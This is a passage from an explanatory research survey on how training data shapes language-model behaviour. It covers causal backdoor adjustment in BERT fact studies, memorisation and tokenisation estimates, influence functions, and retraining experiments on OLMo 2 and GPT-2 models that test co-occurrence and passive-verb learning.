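They also question how successful the models are. They tested eight on pairs of sentences such as these:

- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon. (grammatical)
- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon. (ungrammatical)

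Every model except the largest, a Llama model trained on about 9 trillion tokens, gave the ungrammatical continuation the higher probability in the vast majority of cases. Another experiment swapped the first and third tokens of every sentence in English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Models predicted the altered languages better than the real ones, although no human language works this way.

Word frequency may explain some of the failures on the sentence pairs. Ziv and colleagues compared the two probabilities directly, but Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that a model can succeed or fail on such pairs because one of the compared words is more common. Here the model has to prefer "soon" to "you", a very common word. Lan and colleagues instead measured how much the preference changes when "who" becomes "that",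 which cancels any general preference for one word. However, they also concluded that the four networks they tested lacked an adequate knowledge of these constructions.

Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that more recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle another of their constructions, which most of the eight models failed. They can't tell why, because OpenAI hasn't released the training details. They suggest that the training text might include linguistics papers that discuss the construction. For a fully open model, counting such papers in the training text could help settle that.

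### Predictive success as evidence for a theory

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, gives the strongest case for treating predictive success as evidence. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with its square. The physicist writes an equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

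A measured value of α near 0 supports the inverse-square law and a value near 1 supports the alternative, so fitting α is a way of comparing the two theories. Piantadosi argues that training a language model also compares theories, on a vast scale, by searching through possible theories of language for the one that predicts text best. Scientists adjust models of hurricanes and pandemics in a similar way, and nobody objects that this is mere curve fitting.

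He adds that language models are precise enough to run on a computer and to make predictions that can fail. Some architectures predict text much better than others that are equally powerful in principle, and researchers can learn from these differences about the assumptions built into each architecture. They can also alter one part of a network and see which abilities get worse.

Piantadosi concedes that the theory inside a trained model is hard to read, and illustrates this by rewriting the gravity equation in a form that makes the same predictions but hides which value of α corresponds to which law. Among his critics, Kodner, Payne and Heinz argue in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that a scientific theory must offer interpretable explanations as well as predictions. Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, also rejects Piantadosi's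 claim. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, writes from within Chomsky's tradition but partly supports Piantadosi, citing evidence against the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without innate help.

Nguyen's fit lacks a constraint that the physicist has in the gravity example, where one value of α must fit all the measurements. If each measurement could have its own value, a force of 0.4 at distance 2 would fit perfectly with an α of 0.6, and a force of 0.1 at distance 4 with an α of 0.2. Any force between the two laws' predictions would fit, so the physicist would learn nothing about which law is right. Choosing a new n-gram rule for every token gives a similar but more limited freedom, because even the best rule may not match the model's prediction. Michaelov and colleagues' weights are closer to the physicist's single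 α, since the same weights have to work for thousands of words.

Anyone can read one of Nguyen's n-gram rules, but there is no way to tell in advance when it will apply. Piantadosi's language models have the opposite problem, because they give a definite prediction for every context but the theory behind it is hard to read. Back-off is readable and also gives definite predictions. It qualifies as a theory of Nguyen's model by Piantadosi's standard because it could have been wrong about every token, but it is a poor one because it matched the model's top choice only 56.7% of the time.

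## Estimating causal effects without retraining

Few researchers can afford to change the training text and retrain a language model for every corpus statistic that might cause its behaviour. Epidemiologists have a similar problem because they can't make people smoke, so they use observational evidence to estimate what an intervention would have done. Several groups have applied such methods to language models. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the experiment, so its estimate is no more reliable than that assumption.

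### Causal graphs and the backdoor formula

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that there is no direct effect.

Suppose we want to know whether a model gives a certain answer because its training text contains a sentence with exactly that wording. An obvious confounder is coverage, or how much the corpus says about the fact. The graph has three arrows:

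- coverage → exact sentence
- coverage → model's answer
- exact sentence → model's answer

Well-covered facts are more likely to occur in any given wording, and the model can also learn them from other sentences. The sentence and the answer would therefore be correlated even if the last arrow didn't exist. The route that runs back from the sentence to coverage and on to the answer is a backdoor path. To remove its contribution, we compare facts with the same coverage and then average over the levels of coverage:

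P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over z

Here X is whether the sentence occurs, Y is whether the model's answer agrees with it, and z is the level of coverage. The expression do(X) means that somebody sets X, for instance by adding or deleting the sentence. The ordinary probability, for an X that we merely observe, looks almost the same:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X), summed over z

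The ordinary probability and the backdoor formula differ only in how they weight each level of coverage. The ordinary probability uses that level's share among facts with the given value of X, while the backdoor formula uses its share among all the facts.

The table shows an invented case with 100 "treated" facts, whose exact sentence occurs in the corpus, and 100 untreated ones.

| Coverage | Sentence occurs | Sentence does not occur |
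|---|---|---|
| Well-covered facts | 64 of 80 agree (80%) | 14 of 20 agree (70%) |
| Obscure facts | 6 of 20 agree (30%) | 16 of 80 agree (20%) |
| All facts | 70 of 100 agree (70%) | 30 of 100 agree (30%) |

The raw gap is 40 points. But 80% of the treated facts are well covered, compared with 20% of the untreated ones. Of all 200 facts, half are well covered, so the formula gives each level a weight of 0.5:

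- with the sentence: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%
- without the sentence: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The adjusted gap is 10 points, and the other 30 came from coverage.

The formula gives the causal effect only if the adjustment blocks every backdoor path. It also needs treated and untreated facts at each level of coverage. The adjustment must not include anything that X affects. For example, comparing only facts that an earlier checkpoint gave the same probability would remove part of the effect if the sentence had already raised that probability.

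### Three shortcuts in BERT

Elazar and colleagues used the backdoor formula to study how 32 models of the BERT family complete statements of fact. They considered three shortcuts that a model might use instead of knowledge:

- **Exact match.** The model repeats the answer from a sentence that it saw in training.
- **Pattern–object co-occurrence.** The model gives the answer that occurs most often with the wording, such as "debuted on", whatever the subject is.
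- **Subject–object co-occurrence.** The model gives the answer that occurs most often with the subject, whatever the wording says about it.

In their graph, facts about the world affect how often two names co-occur. Facts, co-occurrence and wordings affect which sentences the corpus contains, and the corpus affects the model. The researchers used the graph to work out what to adjust for. They also used matching, which pairs each treated item with the most similar untreated one.

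| Shortcut | Treated item | Matched untreated item | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A fact in a wording that occurs in the corpus | The same fact in a wording that does not | Wording, fact, co-occurrence |
| Pattern–object | A wording with its most frequent answer | The same subject and wording with the next most frequent answer | Whether the full sentence occurs |
| Subject–object | A subject with its most frequent companion | The same subject and wording with the next most frequent companion | Co-occurrence, in five bands |

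Ordinary questions are a poor test of the subject–object shortcut. In the corpus, the web browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. "Apple" is both the correct completion of "Safari is a product of" and the company that appears most often with Safari. The researchers wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which change the relation but keep the type of answer, such as "Safari was sold to", which also calls for a company. A model that relied only on the subject would still answer "Apple". In the paper's example the model answered "Boeing", which the shortcut did not predict, although it did predict the answer in the negated Paris example described earlier.

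The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERT-base models | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| BERT-base before any training | −0.45 | −2.88 | 0.29 |

If the causal graph is right, making an answer the one that appears most often with the subject raises BERT-base's chance of giving it by 18.54 percentage points. The 25 retrained models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. Their subject–object effects had a standard deviation of 0.58, so the result doesn't depend on one particular training run.

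The exact-match effect is much less secure. Elazar and colleagues calculated that a model that always gave the correct answer would show an effect of 1.62, more than half of BERT-base's 2.95. The pattern–object estimates are also noisy. They ranged from −3.52 to 3.58 among untrained models, which no text could have influenced, so the estimate of 3.1 for the trained ALBERT-base is hard to distinguish from zero.

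The averages combine very different effects for different kinds of fact. Across the 25 models, the subject–object effect was 57.64 points for capitals, 1.93 for places of birth and almost zero for occupations. A test set with more capitals would have given a larger average.

RoBERTa was trained on the same text as BERT, but in RoBERTa, unlike in BERT, the pattern–object effect was the larger of the two co-occurrence effects. The influence of a corpus statistic therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the text. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because BERT was also trained to decide whether one sentence follows another, while RoBERTa was not.

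### What the estimates take for granted

Elazar and colleagues drew the graph themselves and revised it until they agreed. Another team might draw it differently, and the data can't settle every such disagreement. Their graph treats co-occurrence as something that affects which sentences the corpus contains, which is questionable because a co-occurrence count is just a total over those sentences. This makes the imagined intervention ambiguous. In the paper's illustration, Barack Obama co-occurs most often with Chicago, and the researchers ask what the model would predict if Washington took Chicago's place. They could make that change by deleting sentences about Chicago or by adding sentences about Washington, and the two methods might produce different models.

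The matching for exact match also doesn't control for how common each wording is. Each pair contains the same fact in two wordings, but a common wording is more likely to occur with any given fact and may also be easier for the model to complete. Only the formula is supposed to adjust for this.

A different objection concerns the anti-patterns. The researchers accept that a good model may rely on associations when it doesn't know a fact, as when it guesses that a physicist called Enrico Fermi was born in Rome. They argue that this doesn't excuse errors on their questions, because the facts come from a knowledge base built on Wikipedia, which was part of the training text. That is a fair reply for the original questions but not for all the anti-patterns. Nobody sold Safari, so a model asked who did can use little except association. A model that relies on association in that case might still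 use the word "capital" when it answers an ordinary question about Paris.

The most general problem is unmeasured confounders. The adjustment works only if the researchers observed every variable that affects both the statistic and the answer, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues themselves call strong and untestable. Later papers can omit this condition. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) states that Elazar and colleagues' study causally established the connection between co-occurrence and factual answers, but that conclusion holds only if the graph is correct and complete.

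### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The usual way to deal with unmeasured confounders is a sensitivity analysis, which Elazar and colleagues left to future work. The researcher asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for the whole estimate, and then judges whether anything that strong is likely to exist. In the simplest case, the confounder is either present or absent and changes the outcome by the same amount for treated and untreated items. Then

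bias = effect of the confounder on the outcome × difference in how common it is

The difference is measured between treated and untreated items after adjustment. In the invented case above, a hidden confounder that raised agreement by 20 percentage points could explain the adjusted 10-point gap if it were 50 percentage points more common among treated facts than among untreated facts with the same coverage.

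We can do the same rough calculation for BERT-base. Some names, such as "University of Warsaw", give the answer away. Suppose such a hint raises the model's chance of giving that answer by 40 points. Hints could then account for the whole subject–object effect of 18.54 points only if they were about 46 points more common for the object that appears most often with a subject than for the second most frequent one, for example 56% against 10%. A researcher could check this by reading a sample of pairs. For the exact-match effect of 2.95 points, a difference of about 7 points would be enough, so a fairly modest confounder could explain all of it.

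A full analysis would consider several confounders at once and include statistical uncertainty, but it would not correct a badly defined intervention or a causal graph with an arrow pointing the wrong way. Researchers have since tested the role of co-occurrence in newer models by retraining.

### Using the order of the training text

Hidden confounders are less of a worry when chance decides which items receive the treatment. This happens in ordinary training because developers shuffle the text, so when a passage appears doesn't depend on its content. Researchers can therefore treat the order as a natural experiment.

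Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorisation in the Pythia models. They define memorisation as the causal effect that training on a passage has on how well the model predicts it. We can observe the model's prediction after training on the passage, but not the prediction the same model would have made without it. The simplest substitute is the model's average score on passages it never trained on, but those may be harder or easier to predict than the training passages to begin with.

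The researchers therefore used a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in score on trained passages) − (change in score on held-out passages)

A passage's score is the log probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose the average score on one group of passages rises from −5,000 just before the model trains on them to −4,950 afterwards, while the average score on held-out passages rises from −5,100 to −5,070 over the same stretch of training. Difference-in-differences subtracts the held-out change from the trained change, which gives an effect of 50 − 30 = 20. Comparing only the later scores would give 120, mostly because the trained passages were easier to predict from the start.

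The method depends on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on these passages, the model would have improved on them as much as it did on the held-out ones. The two groups can differ in difficulty, but the model must not be getting better at one kind of text faster than at the other.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

Random order makes parallel trends plausible, but Pythia's developers removed near-duplicates from the training text and may not have removed them from the held-out text. If the remaining duplicates made the held-out passages easier to learn from other text, the estimate would be too low.

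Lesci and colleagues scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They found that training on a passage had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was higher. Much of the effect then faded. The lasting effect was larger in bigger models, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. At the end of the first pass through the corpus, memorisation was strongest for the passages used most recently in training. The memorisation pattern in the model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the one with 12 billion.

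These results conflict with those of Pythia's developers, who found that a passage's position made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the studies used different measures and statistics. The developers' kind of measure counts a passage as memorised if the model can reproduce it word for word, which assumes that the model couldn't have done so without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage but not for a short or predictable one.

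Difference-in-differences also helps separate memorization from general learning. If training on a passage about chemistry helps the model predict held-out passages about chemistry, subtracting the improvement on held-out passages removes some of that shared benefit. The estimate therefore mostly reflects what the model learned about the passage itself. But it is an average over a group of passages, and it measures the effect of training on them, not the effect of a corpus statistic such as frequency.

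### A cutoff in the tokenizer's vocabulary

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines a confounder that affects many frequency studies. Tokenizers usually store common strings as single tokens and split rarer ones. A model may give a common word a higher probability because the word appeared more often in training, or because the model has to predict only one token instead of two.

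Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary wouldn't separate these explanations, because the words inside are more frequent. In the most common method of building a vocabulary, a program repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens as a new token and stops at a size the developers chose beforehand, such as 32,000. The last strings added are very similar to the first ones left out. The researchers compared these two groups at the cutoff with a regression discontinuity design. They fitted a line to the average log probability of each string against its place in the ranking, allowed for a jump at the cutoff, and took the size of the jump as the effect of being a single token.

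The main assumption is continuity, which means that without the difference in tokenisation, the average log probability would change smoothly across the cutoff. This would fail if something else changed abruptly there, but the cutoff is just a round number, so it is hard to think of anything else that would change at that point.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had not had their own tokens. The difference of 2.88 means the strings were roughly 17 times as probable with their own tokens. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, which made them 2.7 times as probable. The estimate was unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 strings around the cutoff but steady when they used at least 1,000 on each side.

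A perfect model would not show this effect, because it would give a string the same probability however the tokenizer split it. In the small model, the effect dropped sharply at the start of training and then grew again, and in the largest models it did not shrink over training. Studies that relate word frequency to probability should therefore take tokenisation into account. The figures of 17 and 2.7 describe strings near the cutoff, not every word, although the flat trend on either side suggests that the effect is similar further away.

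The design avoids training a second model with a different vocabulary, but it requires the list of strings that the tokenizer would have added to its vocabulary next. Lesci and colleagues couldn't get this list even for Pythia and OLMo, so they built their own tokenizers and trained their own models.

### Influence functions

All of these methods estimate average effects over many items. To find out which documents were responsible for one particular answer, researchers often use influence functions, which estimate how the answer's probability would change if they removed a single document and trained the model again. The standard formula is

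influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

L is the training loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest. If the answer and the document have similar gradients, training on the document also made the answer more likely. The Hessian matrix H describes how the loss curves around the trained model, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

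The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. In the memorisation study, Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically satisfy none of the necessary assumptions. Experiments are needed to tell whether the scores are useful anyway.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to ask whether models retrieve the answers to simple mathematics problems or apply a general method. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training passages by their influence on its responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential passages for each question.

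| Result | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope problems with a formula or code for slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Passages that were influential for one slope problem tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models learn procedures, such as how to calculate a slope, from documents that explain or apply them. To test whether the problems' similar wording could explain the correlation, they used questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation.

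The 5 million passages contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training text, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may instead have retrieved answers from rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for simple subtraction and multiplication. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but not among the most influential passages.

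That last result is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems. A step such as 7 − 4 = 3 must occur in many documents. A model that had memorised it would barely change if one of those documents were removed, so each should have a low influence score under either explanation. The correlation between problems with different numbers is better evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a model that had memorised the answers would rely on the same documents for all of them.

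### Checking influence scores against known causes

Researchers have tested influence functions by setting up cases where they know which text caused a behaviour. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 further on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The resulting model complied with 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. Yet three influence methods ranked a harmful example first for at most 7.3% of the test responses. Ranking the training examples by how similar their internal representations were to those of the response put a harmful one first in 97.7% of cases. The test covered only further training on a small data set, and the influence methods required less computation than the one that Ruis and colleagues used.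 In their own check, Ruis and colleagues found that removing influential examples from this kind of further training reduced a model's accuracy more than removing random ones.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the first such test on pretraining text. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a given fact or grammatical construction. For items that only the model trained on the full text got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten in one corpus and 26% in the other contained both names.

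Many of the remaining sentences were loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Such indirect evidence supports a pattern without containing an instance of it. For facts, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The low scores for facts could therefore mean that the influence functions missed the sentences that taught the fact, or that the model relied partly on associations with a single name. The researchers had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was too common, but they did not count these as successes.

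In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model further on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. The best influence method found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but less than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. Another method, closely related to the one in the study of procedural knowledge, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

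Part of the problem is the loss. If a model predicts a token with probability p, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would without this factor, even if that token states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 points.

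This is another reason to expect low scores for documents that contain 7 − 4 = 3, since a trained model predicts the 3 with great confidence. Ruis and colleagues divided each passage's score by the size of its gradient before they looked for answers. That compensates for a passage that is easy to predict throughout, but not for one easy token in a harder passage. The correlation between slope problems is harder to explain this way, although the researchers found that some of it came from the formatting of the steps rather than the procedure.

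## Checking the result by retraining on changed text

Causal graphs and influence functions estimate how a model would have differed if its training text had been different. With a fully open model, researchers can test this directly without retraining from scratch. They can return to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next and train only as far as the following checkpoint. Nadkarni and colleagues turned this into a general procedure and used it to test whether co-occurrence affects which facts a model learns.

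### Rewriting one stretch of training

The procedure has four steps:

1. Select test questions that show the behaviour at a particular checkpoint. To study learning, the researchers chose facts that the model got right for the first time at that checkpoint and kept getting right until a much later one, which excludes most lucky guesses.
2. Search the text between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that may have caused the behaviour, such as those that mention both "Paris" and "France".
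3. Change those documents. In most of the experiments, the researchers replaced each one with an unrelated document from the next stretch of text. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens, so the amount of text and the order of the other documents stayed the same.
4. Return to the previous checkpoint, restore the state of the training procedure, train on the changed text, and compare the result with models retrained on the original text.

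The last comparison needs repeated runs. Even with the same starting point and the same text in the same order, Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different models each time, which they attribute to splitting the work among many processors. They selected only questions that the original model answered correctly, so no other run could score higher. In their experiments with exam questions, models retrained on unchanged text answered 78% to 90% of the selected questions correctly. Someone who compared a model retrained on changed text directly with the original model would therefore mistake 10 to 22 points of noise for an effect of the text.

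### Removing co-occurrences from OLMo 2's training text

The main experiment tested OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on about 9,250 facts of twelve kinds, such as capitals, citizenship and the makers of products. The models had to choose each answer from a list of candidates. At two points in each model's training, the researchers selected between 62 and 367 newly learned facts and replaced documents in the training text just before that point. They then retrained the model five times on each version of the text.

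| Documents replaced | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Accuracy on the selected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that mention both the subject and the object of a fact | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | Lower, but still 30.7–66.5 points above the majority baseline |
| Those that mention either one | 17.3–43.7% | 28.2–53.4% | No learning left |

The majority baseline is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact. In both experiments, accuracy hardly changed on the facts the researchers hadn't selected.

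They also tried the opposite, moving documents with co-occurrences forward from the next stretch of text so that the model saw them earlier. Accuracy on the facts that the model was about to learn rose in all four cases, though not to 100%.

These results confirm part of the observational finding. Elazar and colleagues' estimate for BERT depended on a causal graph without hidden confounders. Here the researchers changed the text themselves, so a person's fame or a question's ease can't explain the difference between the runs. They also changed much less text than Kandpal and colleagues, who deleted 30% of a corpus, and kept the text the same length.

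The results also show that the recent co-occurrences alone did not turn wrong answers into right ones, because accuracy stayed far above the majority baseline when they were removed. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a model could learn with no co-occurrences at all. The changed stretch made up only 5% to 25% of the training up to that point, and the earlier text still contained the same pairs of names. The model may have almost learned a fact by step 2,000 that it first got right at step 2,150.

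The second row of the table is harder to interpret. Many of the answers are countries, languages or cities, so the researchers had to replace almost everything that mentioned, say, Canada. A model that had not been trained on the word "Canada" for a while might rank it low for every question. Accuracy on the other facts stayed stable, which is evidence against this, since many of them presumably have the same answers. But most of those were facts the model had already learned or was not close to learning, and newly learned facts are easy to disturb, as the noise between identical runs shows. A stricter control would replace the same number of random documents and test the same newly learned facts.

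### What the matched documents say

Nadkarni and colleagues estimated how many of the matched documents state the fact by giving GPT-5 a sample of up to 20 per question and asking whether each contained enough information to answer it. The share that did ranged from 9.8% to 61.3% across data sets and matching methods. Between 39.8% and 91.8% were at least on a related topic. One researcher labelled a smaller sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 moderately well.

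So a large share of the replaced documents probably couldn't have taught the fact directly. This leaves two possible explanations for the drop in accuracy. The model may have learned the fact only from the minority of documents that state it, or it may also have learned from documents that merely mention both names. In a further test, the researchers replaced the matched documents with others that expressed the same kind of relation between different names, such as another country and its capital. Accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated replacements, so the drop came from removing that particular pair of names, not from removing sentences about capitals in general. But this test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the replacement removed both the documents that state the fact and those that only mention the two names.

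A researcher could use GPT-5's labels to sort the matched documents into those that state the fact and those that only mention both names, then replace equal numbers from each group in separate training runs. If accuracy fell only when documents stating the fact were replaced, the raw co-occurrence count would be a stand-in for the number of statements.

### Pronouns and exam questions

The same procedure works for other behaviours. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," a model has to identify which person "she" refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues selected pairs of sentences that a model got right when the pronoun fit the stereotype of a profession and wrong when it did not. They then swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns in training documents that mention those professions. The swaps affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but at most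 0.7% of the tokens.

The gap in accuracy shrank in both models, more so in the smaller one. The documents were otherwise unchanged, so a change of topic can't explain this. But a pronoun could be swapped if it appeared in the same document as "developer" or "designer", even if it referred to someone else. The swaps may have taught the model to connect "she" with "developer", or they may simply have made "she" more likely everywhere. Testing professions whose documents nobody had changed would help distinguish these explanations. The samples were also small. One of the four comparisons used 18 pairs of sentences, so each pair accounted for more than 5 percentage points.

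Exam questions often have no obvious pair of names to search for. For three sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers searched with BM25, which matches words, and with DPR, which compares vectors computed from the question and the document. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question and retrained three times.

| Questions | Parameters | Original text (%) | BM25 documents replaced (%) | DPR documents replaced (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
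|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Replacing the documents that BM25 found always did more damage than replacing those that DPR found. GPT-5 also judged the BM25 documents relevant more often, so BM25 may well be better at finding the text from which a model learns an answer. But the BM25 replacements also changed more text in all six comparisons. For example, with the smaller model and SciQ, they changed 18.9% of the tokens, while the DPR replacements changed 10.3%. A fair comparison would need to replace equal amounts of text.

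Not all of these drops are clearly larger than the noise. The standard error of the difference between two averages, each from n runs with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, is

standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

On MMLU, the smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.8 on the original text and 2.8 after the DPR replacement. With three runs each, the 3.8-point drop is a little over twice its standard error of about 1.7, which is not enough to rule out chance with so few runs. The 41.5-point drop on SciQ is about 27 times its standard error. These standard errors account only for differences between training runs, not for the choice of test questions. The smaller model's OpenBookQA results come from 47 questions, and a different 47 could give a noticeably different average.

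### Verbs that resist the passive

In one case, involving grammar, the same researchers started with a correlation and then retrained language models to test it. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted three days" but not "Three days was lasted by the meeting." They can't have learned this only from never hearing "was lasted by", because most people have never heard "was defenestrated by" either, yet they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer."

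One possible explanation is entrenchment, in which a learner who hears a verb many times in the active and almost never in the passive concludes that the passive is wrong. "Defenestrate" is too rare to support that conclusion. Another is that the passive suits verbs whose object is affected by the action. "Drop" is such a verb because dropping a cup moves it, but "last" is not, because a meeting that lasts three days doesn't affect the days. The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text because verbs like "last" both have unaffected objects and rarely occur in the passive.

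Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as a child hears by the age of 13. They measured each verb's passive drop:

passive drop = score of the active sentence − score of the passive sentence

A model's score is based on the log probability it assigns to the sentence, and a person's score is a rating from 0 to 100. The models' passive drops correlated at 0.71 with those of English speakers, so the models had largely learned which verbs are exceptions. The ratio of active to passive sentences in the training text correlated at only 0.21 with the models' passive drops. Leong and Linzen pointed out that even this weak relation might not be causal, since a verb's meaning could affect both how often it appears in the passive and how acceptable it is there.

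The counting method may explain part of the weakness. The earlier counts of active sentences included every sentence that wasn't passive, even ones like "benefits that last longer", which have no object and so can't be made passive. In the follow-up, *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) counted only active sentences with an object or a clause in its place. This reduced the count for "last" from 5,666 to 723, compared with four apparent passives. The logarithm of the new ratio correlated at 0.62 with people's passive drops. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.21, which was based on the models' judgments and the older counts.

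### Separating frequency from meaning

Leong and Linzen then changed the text and trained new models from scratch. To test frequency, they took four verbs that people readily use in the passive and deleted sentences until each verb had the same ratio of active to passive sentences as "last", "cost" or "resemble". For example, "drop" went from 1,146 passive sentences to 18 but kept almost all of its 3,279 active ones. They trained five models on each of the twelve corpora.

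The passive drop of the altered verb rose by 2 to 4 points in all twelve cases, while that of the other verbs didn't change significantly. If the scores use natural logarithms, the passive became about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to the active. Frequency therefore has a clear effect, even though the 2023 correlation was weak. Comparing "last" with "drop" mixes the effect of frequency with that of the verbs' other differences, while retraining changes the frequency of "drop" and leaves its other properties largely alone.

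But the altered verbs mostly remained more acceptable in the passive than the verbs whose ratios they now matched. Only one pair converged, partly because "resemble" unexpectedly became more acceptable. If only the ratio mattered, every pair should have converged.

To test meaning, the researchers replaced verbs like "drop" with "last", "cost" or "resemble" in active sentences. In one sentence, a pilot worried about a bomb "lasted it into the water". For each sentence they added for a verb, they removed one of that verb's ordinary active sentences, so the verb's ratio of active to passive stayed the same. The passive drop of the three verbs fell by an average of 1.25 points when the researchers altered 30% of the active sentences and 2.53 points at 70%. For unaltered verbs, it fell by less than 0.2.

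The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Leong and Linzen suggest this is because about 87% of the sentences with "last" have no object, and they did not change those sentences. Even the larger alteration affected only 9% of the occurrences of "last".

It is less certain that the experiment isolated meaning. Putting "resemble" where "drop" used to be gives it all the neighbouring words that "drop" had, including those in phrases such as "drop off". The models might then treat the two verbs as similar in general, and accept "resemble" in the passive because they accept "drop" there, without representing whether the object is affected.

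In the third experiment, the researchers invented a verb and inserted it in up to 2,000 active training sentences, but in no passive ones. For some models, it replaced verbs that strongly affect their object, as in "The thief robbed the jewelry store," and for others, verbs that do not, as in "The property bordered the national park." The verb's passive drop grew with the number of active sentences containing it, which again supports entrenchment. With more examples, sentences with the verb became more probable overall, but the active versions gained more than the passive ones.

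In the test of meaning, the passive drop was larger for verbs with affected objects, although the hypothesis, as stated earlier in the paper, predicts a smaller one. The result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Leong and Linzen nevertheless count it as support and conclude that frequency and meaning contribute independently. The evidence for frequency is strong, because deleting passives and adding actives both had the predicted effect. The evidence for meaning comes only from moving verbs into new sentences, and it is open to the objection about general similarity.

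### The verb or its competitor

The frequency effect also has more than one possible explanation. Each additional active sentence gives the model more experience of the verb, but it also shows another way to express the passive's meaning. Under statistical preemption, only exposure to the alternative matters. On this theory, people reject "She donated the library the books" because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where the first form would have worked just as well. Under entrenchment, as supporters of preemption define it, frequent use of "donate" in any construction would have the same effect.

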